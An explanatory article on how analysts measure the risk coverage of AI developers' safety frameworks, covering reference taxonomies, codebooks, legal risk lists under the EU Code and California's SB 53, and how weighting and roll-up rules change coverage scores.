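# How analysts measure the risk coverage of AI safety frameworks

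## What it means to measure a framework's risk coverage

A safety framework is a published policy that describes how an AI developer identifies, evaluates and mitigates severe risks from its most capable models. Analysts measure a framework's risk coverage by comparing its text with a list of risks and calculating the share of those risks that it addresses. They have to choose the list, decide which passages count and define what it means to "address" a risk, so two careful teams can read the same framework and publish different figures.

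### What the documents contain

Companies give their frameworks different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023, and the first company policy appeared that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish a framework, and four more joined later. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published one: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI, NVIDIA, Cohere, Magic, Naver and G42.

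Some large developers are missing from that list. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that Mistral and Zhipu AI (now Z.ai) signed the Seoul commitments but did not publish a framework, and that Alibaba and DeepSeek did neither. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index*, which grades nine companies on safety, still recommended that all four publish a full framework.

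The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR excerpts, shows how the parts fit together. It tracks three risk domains: biological and chemical threats, cybersecurity, and AI that improves itself. In the biological and chemical domain, a model crosses the High threshold when it can give people with only basic relevant training meaningful help in creating a known threat. OpenAI evaluates its models for that ability and has committed not to deploy a model that crosses the threshold until safeguards sufficiently minimise the risk. A higher threshold, Critical, requires safeguards even during development. As part of the framework's governance, an internal Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models (accounts of how a capability could lead to severe harm) behind the thresholds.

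Not every framework has all of these parts. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. According to Stelling and colleagues, nine of the twelve developers monitor only two to four risk domains, usually some mix of cyberattacks, CBRN weapons (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI systems. Most of them give no reason for leaving a risk out.

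### Why the law has raised the stakes

Most risk management in the industry remains voluntary, according to the second International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), but a few jurisdictions have started to write parts of it into law. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. Its framework requirement applies to developers that train models with very large amounts of computing power and, according to the California Assembly's analysis of the bill, have over $500 million in annual revenues.

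Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, these developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework, and review it at least once a year. If they materially change it, they must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with it. Stelling and colleagues put the maximum fine for violating one's own framework at $1 million per violation, but add that it remains legally unclear what would count as a violation. A company's own wording therefore partly determines what the state can hold it to, and a regulator has less basis for enforcement on a risk the company never wrote about.

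The European Union reaches a similar result differently. Its AI Act places obligations on providers of the most advanced general-purpose models, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is a voluntary way of meeting them. Companies that sign up to the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* commit to creating and implementing a framework, notifying the EU's AI Office of it, and including a changelog with every update to explain what changed and why. Providers may show compliance by other means, according to the *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), which gave 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce the underlying rules.

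New York and Illinois have since approved laws similar to California's. In *Toward a Federal Framework*, the think tank CSIS compared nine legislative and voluntary schemes and found that they all call for developers to have a safety framework but differ on which risks it should cover. Whether a framework covers the risks it should now matters legally, and the answer depends on whose list of risks the analyst uses.

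### From a document to a number

Content analysis is an established social science method for turning documents into data. The analyst starts with a reference taxonomy, a structured list of the things to look for, which here are risks. Each entry in the list is a category. The analyst then uses a codebook, a set of written definitions and decision rules for matching text to the categories. Coders, who are people or, increasingly, language models, follow the codebook to assign passages or scores to categories, which is called coding.

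A codebook is most useful for passages that could be coded more than one way. For instance, Cohere explains in its framework that it sets aside radiological and nuclear risks because studies of their likelihood are still immature. Coders could defend counting those risks as either addressed or unaddressed, as long as the codebook contains a rule for such cases and they apply it to every company.

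Coders also need to know how much text to judge at a time. This unit of coding may be a sentence, a commitment or a whole document. The methodologist Klaus Krippendorff considered the choice of unit the one that most shapes a content analysis and is least visible in its results. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) applies this point to safety frameworks. Its own unit is the commitment, meaning any statement in which a developer binds itself to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". A coder who judged the same document sentence by sentence would get a different count of findings.

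Once the coders have finished, their scores go into a coverage matrix, a table with frameworks on one side and risk categories on the other. The simplest matrix holds a 1 where the framework addresses the category and a 0 where it does not. For each framework the coverage figure is then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{categories addressed}}{\text{categories listed}}$$

Suppose the reference taxonomy has three categories: biological weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. METR's December 2025 survey includes a table of the threat models in each framework, which is enough to fill in a small matrix without consulting the full frameworks.

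| Framework | Biological weapons | Cyberattacks | Harmful manipulation | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3/3 = 100% |
| Meta | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2/3 = 67% |
| Cohere | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 = 33% |

Cohere's single point depends on counting malware, which METR lists among the malicious uses that Cohere covers, as a cyberattack risk. If the codebook reserves that category for attacks on, say, critical infrastructure, Cohere's score falls to zero. Google DeepMind, which has a perfect score, also tracks misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) and the automation of machine learning research. Neither affects its score, because the formula counts only the three risks on the analyst's list.

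Counting how many frameworks cover each risk category shows coverage across the industry. Of the twelve frameworks in METR's table, eleven cover biological weapons, ten cover cyberattacks (eleven if Cohere's coverage of malware counts), and two, Google DeepMind's and NVIDIA's, cover manipulation. Three categories and twelve frameworks make 36 cells, so average coverage is 23/36, or 64%, without Cohere's malware and 24/36, or 67%, with it. Neither average shows that most of the gaps are in manipulation, which ten of the twelve frameworks don't cover.

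These figures can also go out of date. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic replaced the version that METR read, so anyone repeating the exercise today would first have to check which text is in force.

### Four questions behind one figure

NVIDIA gets a 1 for manipulation because METR's table has "Persuasion and Manipulation" among the potential risks in its framework. A reader who sees that 1, or a percentage built out of many such marks, may take it as an answer to any of these questions:

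1. Does the framework mention the risk?
2. Does it treat the risk in detail, for example with thresholds, evaluations and safeguards?
3. Is that treatment adequate, so that the risk would stay acceptably low if the company carried it out?
4. Does the company do what it wrote?

A matrix of ones and zeros records only whether a framework mentions each risk category. Analysts use "breadth" for the number of categories a framework addresses and "depth" for how fully it addresses each one. NVIDIA's and Google DeepMind's frameworks look quite different in depth. Google DeepMind built its framework around capability thresholds, whereas METR found none in NVIDIA's. The matrix still gives both companies the same mark for manipulation. Graded scores can distinguish them, because a coder can see in the text whether a framework sets a threshold.

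Adequacy is harder to measure, and analysts can't judge it from a framework's text alone. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own work. They check whether a framework describes a process, so a company could score well for defining thresholds even if it set them too high to catch a dangerous model before release. It could also promise outside audits and then pick auditors without the expertise or independence to do the job. To judge adequacy, an analyst would need internal documents and data on whether the safeguards work.

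When a framework has no threshold for some risk, the coder does learn something about its adequacy, because a missing threshold cannot be a good one. Stelling and colleagues similarly read a low score as a sign that the company's risk management, at least as its framework describes it, is probably not good enough. That inference seems sound, but the reverse does not hold, because text that is present may describe good or bad practice. A low score also reflects only what is in the document, and a company may do more in private than it has put in writing.

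A company may also do less than its framework promises. Stelling and colleagues cite xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card (the customary public summary of a model's properties and test results) although it had committed in its framework to share evaluation results. The Future of Life Institute found that conduct at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI fell short of their leaders' reassuring public messages, and concluded that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". That verdict covers far more than safety frameworks, so it is weak evidence about any particular promise in one. Even careful coding of xAI's framework would not have exposed the missing model card, because the text did contain the promise. California's ban on misleading statements about compliance gives companies a reason to do what their frameworks say, but checking whether they do is a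 job for auditors and regulators.

### What analysts have coded so far

Whether a document mentions a risk, and in how much detail, varies with the kind of document. A usage policy sets out what customers may not do with a model, a statute binds whole classes of companies, and a safety framework commits one developer to a way of managing its own risks. Most published work that codes documents for risk coverage has not looked at safety frameworks alone.

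*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) draws its taxonomy from usage policies and laws. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024), a safety test built on that taxonomy, counts these sources as eight government frameworks from the EU, the United States and China, and 16 policies from nine companies. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *MIT AI Governance Map* covers more than 1,000 laws, regulations, standards and similar documents, most of them from the United States. A language model sorted these documents by the risks they address.

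Two studies concentrate on safety frameworks. Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI assessed the frameworks of all twelve companies that have published one, using 65 criteria that mostly concern how a company manages risk. Zhu traced commitments through successive versions of the frameworks that developers have revised, looking at what changed and whether the company disclosed it. Neither study set out to measure coverage of a long list of risks.

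*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, comes closest to a full coverage matrix that includes safety frameworks. It scores 21 laws, declarations and company frameworks against 29 kinds of risk. The 21 include Anthropic's, Google DeepMind's and OpenAI's frameworks, as well as the EU AI Act and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the 2023 AI Safety Summit.

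## Choosing the reference list of risks

An analyst's choice of reference taxonomy sets the denominator of the coverage figure, and so determines much of the result before the analyst reads any framework. Google DeepMind's framework scored 100% on a list of three risks (biological weapons, cyberattacks and manipulation). If the list also included bias and privacy, which the framework does not track, the score would be 3/5, or 60%. Instead of writing a list from scratch, an analyst can use one that researchers merged from the literature, that lawmakers set, or that experts or companies selected.

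### Lists merged from the literature

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a public database of AI risks with a taxonomy for sorting them. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues built it by finding 43 documents that classify AI risks and extracting 777 risks from them (*The AI Risk Repository*, 2024). They then tried to fit each risk into an existing taxonomy of language model risks. When risks didn't fit, they changed or added categories and tried again. Most of the risks that didn't fit concerned safety failures in AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and competition between developers or other failures of governance.

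The result has seven domains:

- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harms
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The MIT AI Risk Repository's taxonomy originally had 23 subdomains, and the team has since added a 24th for risks that arise when several AI systems interact. The database has grown faster. Three rounds of additions had taken it past 1,700 risks by December 2025, according to the repository's *Repository Update* (2025).

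Slattery and colleagues also counted how many of the 23 subdomains each source document mentioned. The average was 34%. The broadest document, by Gabriel and colleagues, reached 16 of 23, or 70%, and the narrowest mentioned two. The paper prints the average as "7 out of 23 (34%)", which looks like a mistake, since 7/23 is 30%. A table in the same paper settles the matter. It gives the share of documents that mention each subdomain, from 63% for unfair discrimination down to 2% for AI welfare and rights, and adding up all 23 shares gives the average number of subdomains per document:

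$$\frac{0.63 + 0.34 + \dots + 0.02}{23} = \frac{7.74}{23} \approx 34\%$$

The percentage is right, and the "7" appears to be 7.7 with the decimal cut off.

These documents were catalogues of AI risks rather than safety frameworks, and Slattery and colleagues had already excluded any that dealt with a single kind of risk or a single industry. If such documents cover only a third of the list on average, a low score for a safety framework is unsurprising. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reported the same figures as a sign that assessments of AI's dangers "are failing to consider all aspects of risk". That may be true, but a merged list would produce low scores even if every author had done a good job.

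Suppose three papers each list two risks. The first lists bias and privacy, the second privacy and cyberattacks, and the third privacy and job losses. The merged list has four entries, so each paper covers 2/4, or 50%, of a list built partly from its own entries. The more the papers differ, the longer the merged list and the lower the average score.

Expanding the list can also lower a document's score even if the document hasn't changed. Gabriel and colleagues covered 16 subdomains, which was 70% of 23 but would be 67% of 24. The 74 documents used in the updated version of the repository paper cover an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, with a range of 1 to 20. An analyst who reports that a safety framework covers 20% of the repository's subdomains should therefore also give the source documents' average of about a third.

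One of the documents added to the repository in December 2025 was a risk management framework from Shanghai AI Lab and Concordia AI. Anyone who codes that framework against the repository will be comparing it partly with its own risks. The effect is probably small because the repository has 74 sources, but it would grow if the team added many more company frameworks.

### Lists set by law

Legal lists are much shorter. Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice agree to examine four "specified systemic risks" for every model the Code covers. The European Commission defines them roughly as follows:

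- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials.
- **Loss of control:** people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- **Cyber offence:** enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** enabling the strategic distortion of behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or high-stakes decision-makers.

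These four risks are a minimum, and signatories must also search for other systemic risks, starting from five broad types: risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Commission's examples include discrimination, privacy, the environment, concentration of power and child sexual abuse material. Signatories do not have to treat all of these as systemic. The AI Act's definition, which the European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) reprints, requires a systemic risk to be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and to have a significant impact on the EU market.

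An analyst who uses four as the denominator therefore measures only the fixed part of what the Code requires. There is a case for this, because the fixed part carries the stricter duty. A company must define measurable tiers based on what its models can do for each of the four risks, but it may use different criteria for any other systemic risk if tiers don't suit. But the number four came out of negotiation. The law firm Gilbert + Tobin notes that early drafts also listed infringement of fundamental rights. If that entry had stayed, a framework that covered only the present four would score 80% instead of 100%.

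California's SB 53 has one defined term, "catastrophic risk", in place of a list. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy, defines it as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work with a frontier model will contribute materially to "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or to property damage of over $1 billion. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does any of the following:

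- gives "expert-level assistance" in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acts "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" in a way that is either a cyberattack or, if a human had done it, would be murder, assault, extortion or theft
- evades "the control of its frontier developer or user"

The definition excludes risks from information that the public can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. It also excludes lawful activity of the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

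An analyst could count three categories, or four by separating cyberattacks from the other crimes. The threshold also changed during drafting, and an earlier version that the California Assembly analysed set it at more than 100 people. California's Department of Technology must now recommend updates every year to the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but not to the definition of catastrophic risk.

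### Lists chosen by experts and companies

For the second *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio and colleagues selected eight risks with guidance from more than 100 experts. Four come from malicious use: criminal uses of AI-generated content, influence and manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. Two come from malfunctions: unreliable systems and loss of control. The other two are social: effects on the labour market and on human autonomy. The 2025 edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Bengio and colleagues dropped these to focus on risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and to complement other bodies, such as the UN's scientific panel on AI, that consider broader concerns. They did not conclude that the dropped risks had gone away, so an analyst who switched from the first edition to the second would raise most companies' scores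 for a reason unrelated to safety.

Companies have a list of their own. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four features that make a risk suitable for a safety framework:

1. **Heightened marginal risk.** The model adds danger beyond what existing tools, such as search engines, already make possible.
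2. **Severity and scale.** The harm could be catastrophic, meaning severe harm to many people or economic damage in the tens of billions of dollars.
3. **Credibility.** There is a believable path to extreme harm, even if it is unlikely.
4. **Velocity and irreversibility.** The harm could come too fast for a response, or be impossible to undo.

The Forum sees a consensus forming around three domains: CBRN threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour, which includes AI systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. It also reports that every member's framework includes at least two of the three, so no member could score below two-thirds against this list. The list is useful for showing which risks companies agree on, but it is a poor test of whether their frameworks cover enough risks.

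To see the effect of this choice, suppose a framework covers only CBRN weapons, cyberattacks by people or AI systems, and loss of control.

| Reference list | Categories | Covered | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum's consensus domains | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| SB 53's three kinds of conduct | 3 | 3 | 100% |
| EU Code's specified systemic risks | 4 | 3 | 75% |
| *International AI Safety Report* | 8 | 3 | 38% |
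| MIT AI Risk Repository subdomains | 24 | 2 | 8% |

All five rows use the same framework text. The SB 53 row is based on the assumption that covering cyberattacks is enough to cover the whole item, which also includes murder, assault, extortion and theft. In the last row, the numerator also drops, because the repository puts cyberattacks and weapons in one subdomain.

### Whether a narrow scope should count against a framework

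The developer of that framework could object that 8% is an unfair score because the framework was never meant to cover bias, privacy or job losses. The Forum makes this argument for the industry, saying that many developers already have risk management policies for a broad range of harms and that a safety framework adds further scrutiny for the few that could be catastrophic. Some of a framework's measures, such as halting development, make sense only for extreme risks. Biased hiring decisions can harm many people, but the harm usually builds up over time and a company can correct the system, so this risk would probably fail the Forum's fourth test. The Forum adds that countries broadly agree about extreme risks, whereas culture may shape how people see other AI harms.

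SB 53 supports this position to some extent, since it requires a framework only for catastrophic risks, those involving mass casualties or billion-dollar losses. It seems unfair to mark a company down for leaving privacy out of such a document.

The opposing view is that a coverage study should also examine companies' choice of scope. Neil Thompson, who leads the MIT lab behind the repository, told ITPro that his team planned to use the full list to find shortcomings in how organisations respond to AI risk. He worried that everyone might concentrate on one type of risk and overlook others that matter as much. An analyst could not detect this with a reference list that excluded every risk companies leave out of their frameworks.

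Companies also don't always seem to choose their scope by a clear method. The Future of Life Institute compared five companies' 2025 frameworks with the EU Code and found that neither Google DeepMind nor xAI described a formal process for choosing risk domains, though Google DeepMind attributed its choice to "early research". Meta did better, starting from catastrophic outcomes and working back to the events that could cause them. It kept scenarios that were plausible, catastrophic, "net new" and irreparable, criteria close to the Forum's four tests.

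Companies that agree to cover only catastrophic risks may still disagree about what counts as a catastrophe. According to the Institute, OpenAI defined severe harm as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An AI-assisted attack that killed 200 people would fall far short of that threshold but would easily meet California's definition. Manipulation is also disputed. It is one of the EU's four risks but not one of the Forum's three domains, and Anthropic left it out of the May 2025 version of its policy because it considered the risk too poorly understood. The disagreement over scope therefore extends beyond bias and privacy to risks that a regulator already treats as severe.

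Unlike either side, I would focus on who sets the scope. If each company chose the risks its own framework is measured against, every framework could score 100%, because a company could always raise a low score by narrowing its stated aims.

 

The analyst can avoid this by fixing the in-scope risks in advance from an outside list, such as the EU's four, applying them to every company, and reporting the full-list figure alongside. The result for the invented framework would then be "75% of the EU's specified risks; 8% of the MIT subdomains". A reader can see from the first number how well the framework covers the risks a regulator expects it to cover, and from the second how much of the wider field lies outside those risks.

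Another remedy is to test the Forum's claim that other policies deal with the rest. The analyst looks for each subdomain missing from the framework in the company's usage policy, privacy policy and similar documents. If those documents covered ten more subdomains, the company's total would be 12/24, or 50%. That figure belongs in a separate column, because SB 53's duty to comply with a published framework does not automatically extend to a company's other policies.

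### Mapping one list onto another

An analyst can sometimes report against two lists without coding everything twice, by mapping the categories of one list onto the other and carrying the codes across. Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2026), in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance*, call such mapping an important foundation for risk governance because it lets regulators, companies and researchers compare findings recorded under different schemes.

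Analysts start with the full definition of each risk category, since names can mislead. The *International AI Safety Report* uses "systemic risks" to mean effects on jobs and human autonomy, while the EU Code uses the term to cover nerve agents and cyberattacks. Matching the categories by name would pair two that have almost nothing in common.

With the definitions side by side, the analyst takes each category in the first list and looks for one in the second that covers the same events. Going from the EU's four risks to SB 53 gives this:

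| EU Code | Closest part of SB 53 | Match |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon | Clean |
| Loss of control | Evading the control of the developer or user | Close |
| Cyber offence | Cyberattack without meaningful human oversight | Partial |
| Harmful manipulation | None | No counterpart |

The EU and California definitions of CBRN risk match closely, since a passage about a model helping someone build a CBRN weapon counts under both. The EU also includes accidents and California sets a casualty threshold, but these differences would rarely change how analysts code a passage.

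The EU and California definitions of cyber offence only partly overlap. The EU's includes a model that makes hacking easier for criminals, whereas California's covers attacks that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight. A framework that addresses only the risk of helping human hackers would get a 1 on the EU list and a 0 on California's. The analyst therefore can't copy the code from one list to the other and has to reread the passage to check who carries out the attack.

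Manipulation has no counterpart in SB 53. The kinds of conduct it lists don't include a campaign to distort the beliefs of a whole population, although a particular scheme might amount to extortion or theft. The right entry is "not applicable", because readers would take a zero to mean that the company had failed to cover something on California's list.

The last step is to check the second list for items that the first lacks. SB 53 includes murder, assault, extortion and theft by an unsupervised model, and none of the EU's four risks is specifically about those crimes. A framework that covered exactly what California calls catastrophic risk would score 100% on SB 53 but lower on the EU's list, where it would get credit for CBRN and loss of control but none for manipulation. Its EU score would be 3/4 if the codebook accepts unsupervised attacks as enough for cyber offence, and 2/4 if it also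 requires attention to human attackers.

Some mappings work in only one direction. The EU's CBRN and cyber categories both fall into the repository's subdomain for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm. An analyst can easily map the EU categories to the repository, but cannot tell from a 1 in that subdomain which of the two EU risks the framework covers.

### Overlapping categories and mixed lists

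Categories within a single list can overlap too. Qiao and colleagues sort frontier risks into five areas and point out that one incident often belongs to several. Slattery and colleagues give the example of AI-generated disinformation, which fits both their misinformation and malicious actor domains. They put each such risk in only the most relevant category. An analyst who codes a safety framework could follow that rule or award a mark in every category that fits.

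The repository has one subdomain for cyberattacks and weapons and another for AI systems that possess dangerous capabilities. The second one's description also mentions weapons development and cyber-offence, so a passage on biological weapons could fit both. Counting the passage once keeps the invented framework's score at 2/24, or 8%, while counting it under both subdomains raises the score to 3/24, or 13%. Either rule is defensible, but if the codebook doesn't specify which to use, two coders can give the same framework different scores.

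Overlap of this sort often arises because a list mixes capabilities (things a model can do), causes (reasons that harm occurs) and harms (the damage itself). Slattery and colleagues had this problem when they merged their sources, because some authors had classified risks by how they arise and others by the damage they do. The two schemes did not fit together, so the team made two taxonomies. The causal taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system brings about each risk, whether they do so on purpose, and whether it happens before or after deployment. The domain taxonomy, which has 24 subdomains, is meant to record hazards and harms.

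The domain taxonomy still mixes harms, such as environmental harm, with dangerous capabilities and with entries that look more like causes, such as "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure". The repository describes governance failure as inadequate regulation and oversight, and it is hard to tell what a company would have to write to address that. Depending on how strict they are, coders could credit none of the safety frameworks or all of them, since each is an attempt at governance.

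In the Code, the European Commission separates risks from their sources. Besides the four specified risks, it lists 14 model capabilities, 10 propensities (tendencies in how a model behaves) and 13 other sources of risk, such as access to tools or weak security. An analyst who counted all of these as risks would have 41 categories instead of four. A framework with one good chapter on manipulation could then score three times, for the capability to manipulate, the tendency to do it and the resulting harm.

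Companies' own categories raise the same difficulty. One of the three domains in OpenAI's April 2025 framework is AI self-improvement, a capability that the EU Code treats as a possible source of loss of control. If the codebook counts a source of a risk as coverage of that risk, OpenAI gets the mark for loss of control. A stricter codebook would require a passage about people losing control. Assuming that OpenAI's biological and chemical domain is enough for CBRN, the framework scores 3/4 on the EU's risks under the first rule and may score only 2/4 under the second.

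California's legislators dealt with the problem by merging a separate definition of "dangerous capabilities" into "catastrophic risk", according to the California Assembly, so the final text ties what a model does to how much damage results. Analysts can do something similar by counting only harms in the denominator and recording the relevant capabilities and causes in separate columns. OpenAI's self-improvement domain would then go in the capability column, and it would count towards loss of control only where the framework connects the two.

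## Choosing how finely to divide the risks

Two analysts who agree on which risks matter can still publish very different coverage figures if one lists cyberattacks as a single category and the other splits them into ten. The choice matters most when a framework addresses only part of a broad risk.

### One taxonomy at four levels

The AIR 2024 taxonomy, which *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* draws from usage policies and laws, sorts the same risks at four levels, with 4, 16, 45 and 314 categories. For example, "System & Operational Risks" (level 1) includes "Operational Misuses" (level 2), which includes advice in heavily regulated industries (level 3). Level 4 divides that advice into separate entries for fields such as law and accounting.

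The research team built the taxonomy from the bottom up. They read every line of the policies, grouped related passages and rephrased the risks so that different wordings of the same risk would share an entry. They did this by hand to avoid errors from language models. OpenAI's usage policy, for example, prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a qualified professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models covered the same three fields in different wording, so the two policies share those entries. Only Google mentioned accounting and government services, and each became a new level-4 entry.

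This method keeps the list close to what companies and governments write. But a risk can get its own entry just because one company mentioned it, which gives every other company one more entry that its framework may not cover.

At level 3, DeepSeek, Anthropic, OpenAI and Stability AI each covered more than 70% of the 45 categories. A policy earned half a point for each category it mentioned without elaborating. A policy that treats 30 categories in detail and briefly mentions six more would therefore score 33/45, or 73%. It would score 67% if brief mentions earned nothing and 80% if they earned a full point, so the half-point rule alone can determine whether a company exceeds 70%.

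The paper gives no company totals at level 4, but its figures for harassment suggest that they would be much lower than at level 3. Harassment is a single category at level 3, and every company gets full marks for it because every policy mentions it. Level 4 divides it into 11 entries, including bullying, trolling and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). The most thorough policies, from Cohere and DeepSeek, cover six of these, or 55%.

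None of these results are for safety frameworks. The team excluded responsible scaling policies and similar documents because they guide a company's own decisions about releasing a model, and the study covered uses that companies legally prohibit. Anthropic's score of over 70% is for its acceptable use policy. Its Responsible Scaling Policy would presumably score far lower, because the list includes risks such as trolling and monetised sexual content.

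### Turning narrow scores into broad ones

An analyst who codes narrow categories but wants to report on broad ones needs a roll-up rule. If a domain contains $n$ categories and a framework addresses $k$ of them, there are three common-sense options:

- **Any:** the domain counts as covered if $k \geq 1$.
- **All:** the domain counts as covered only if $k = n$.
- **Average:** the domain scores $k/n$.

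Suppose a reference taxonomy has four domains with five categories each. Framework A addresses one category in each of three domains. Framework B addresses all five categories in one domain and nothing else.

| Method | Framework A | Framework B |
|---|---|---|
| Count of categories | 3/20 = 15% | 5/20 = 25% |
| Domains, "any" rule | 3/4 = 75% | 1/4 = 25% |
| Domains, "all" rule | 0/4 = 0% | 1/4 = 25% |
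| Domains, "average" rule | 0.6/4 = 15% | 1/4 = 25% |

Framework A's score ranges from 0% to 75% depending on the rule, and it is higher than Framework B's only under the "any" rule. That rule suits an analyst who wants to know whether a company has noticed a domain. The "all" rule is better for checking a legal minimum, where one missing item may be a breach. The "average" rule gives partial credit, and it matches the plain count of categories here only because the four domains are the same size.

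Stelling and colleagues found that the version of Meta's framework they assessed in 2025 covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks, but not nuclear or radiological risks, persuasion or loss of control. An analyst scoring it on the EU Code's four specified risks has to decide how to count the CBRN category, which is half covered. If the cyber category counts as fully covered, Meta scores 2/4 (50%) under the "any" rule, 1/4 (25%) under the "all" rule and 1.5/4 (38%) under the "average" rule.

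Analysts do not always publish their rule for combining subcategory scores into domain scores. *Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern* scores 29 subcategories of risk from 0 to 3, then reports results for the eight domains that contain them. Anthropic's framework gets 2.3 for alignment and control, which looks like an average. But the author writes that no corporate framework scored a 3 on any subcategory, and scores of 2 or less cannot average 2.3. Either the 2.3 or the claim about subcategory scores is wrong, or the author used some other rule.

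The same post classifies 58% of the domain-level cells as "not addressed". Google DeepMind's framework averages 0.3 on human and societal risks, so if the author rounded to the nearest whole number, that cell became a 0. But to average 0.3, the framework must have scored at least 1 on some part of the domain, so it did address that part.

### Uneven branches as hidden weights

When the headline figure is a plain share of categories, every category has the same weight. A domain's weight is therefore its share of the list:

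$$\text{weight of a domain} = \frac{\text{categories in that domain}}{\text{categories in the whole list}}$$

Suppose a list has ten entries for cyber risk and one for loss of control. A company that addresses every cyber entry and ignores loss of control scores 10/11, or 91%, while a company that does the opposite scores 9%. The analyst may not have meant to treat cyber risk as ten times as important. Cyber risk may have ten entries only because more kinds of cyberattack have established names.

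Economists and statisticians who build indices know this problem well. According to the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), giving every variable equal weight can unbalance an index, because groups with more variables count for more. The handbook also describes weights as "essentially value judgements", whichever method is used to set them.

In AIR 2024, the weights of the four main branches change a great deal depending on the level at which an analyst counts categories. This table shows each branch's share of the total at different levels.

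| Branch | Level 1 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| System and operational | 1/4 = 25% | 6/45 = 13% | 38/314 = 12% |
| Content safety | 1/4 = 25% | 17/45 = 38% | 79/314 = 25% |
| Societal | 1/4 = 25% | 14/45 = 31% | 52/314 = 17% |
| Legal and rights | 1/4 = 25% | 8/45 = 18% | 145/314 = 46% |

The legal and rights branch grows so much at level 4 because the team created many of its entries by combining terms. They paired discriminatory activities with each of 20 protected characteristics, such as race and age, to get 60 entries. They paired privacy violations with types of sensitive data to get another 72. This level of detail suits model testing, since a tester may want to try every combination, but it makes the list a poor denominator for measuring coverage because privacy and discrimination make up 132 of the 314 entries. The team notes that companies don't typically try to mitigate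 each of the 72 privacy violations separately.

Analysts can correct for this by giving each domain equal weight, averaging within each domain and then across domains. Both companies in the cyber example would then score 50%. However, the weights would depend on how the analyst divides the domains. Making cyberattacks on infrastructure a separate domain, for example, would raise the weight of cyber risk again. A single entry can also have a large effect on the score if its domain has few entries. Recoding the one loss-of-control entry would move a company's score by 50 percentage points, compared with five points for a cyber entry.

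Reweighting risk categories sometimes changes measured coverage very little. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) analysed 684 enacted and proposed laws, executive orders and other federal documents using the MIT AI Risk Repository's 24 subdomains. Two of the repository's seven domains, socioeconomic harms and AI system safety, have six subdomains each, so together they carry half the weight when every subdomain counts equally. By the paper's counts, the average subdomain appears in 16.0% of the documents. Giving the seven domains equal weight cuts the combined weight of those two from 50% to 29% but raises the average only to 16.8%, because the documents mention subdomains in those two domains about as often as subdomains in the other five.

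An average over hundreds of documents can hide large changes for individual ones. Equal weighting matters most for a document that covers one domain thoroughly and omits another, as many safety frameworks do.

It also lets a company make up for ignoring one risk by being thorough about another. The OECD handbook calls this compensation and recommends other methods where strength on one goal should not make up for weakness on another. One simple method for coverage studies is to print each framework's lowest domain score beside its average. Both companies in the cyber example would have a lowest score of 0%, which is more informative than their identical averages of 50%.

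### Reporting at two levels

Analysts can also publish a broad and a narrow figure together. For Framework A, they would report "75% of domains, 15% of categories", which shows that it touches many domains but covers little of each. Framework B's figures, 25% of domains and 25% of categories, would suggest that it covers fewer domains much more fully. The invented framework that covered 2 of the repository's 24 subdomains (8%) would also count as covering 2 of 7 domains (29%) under the "any" rule.

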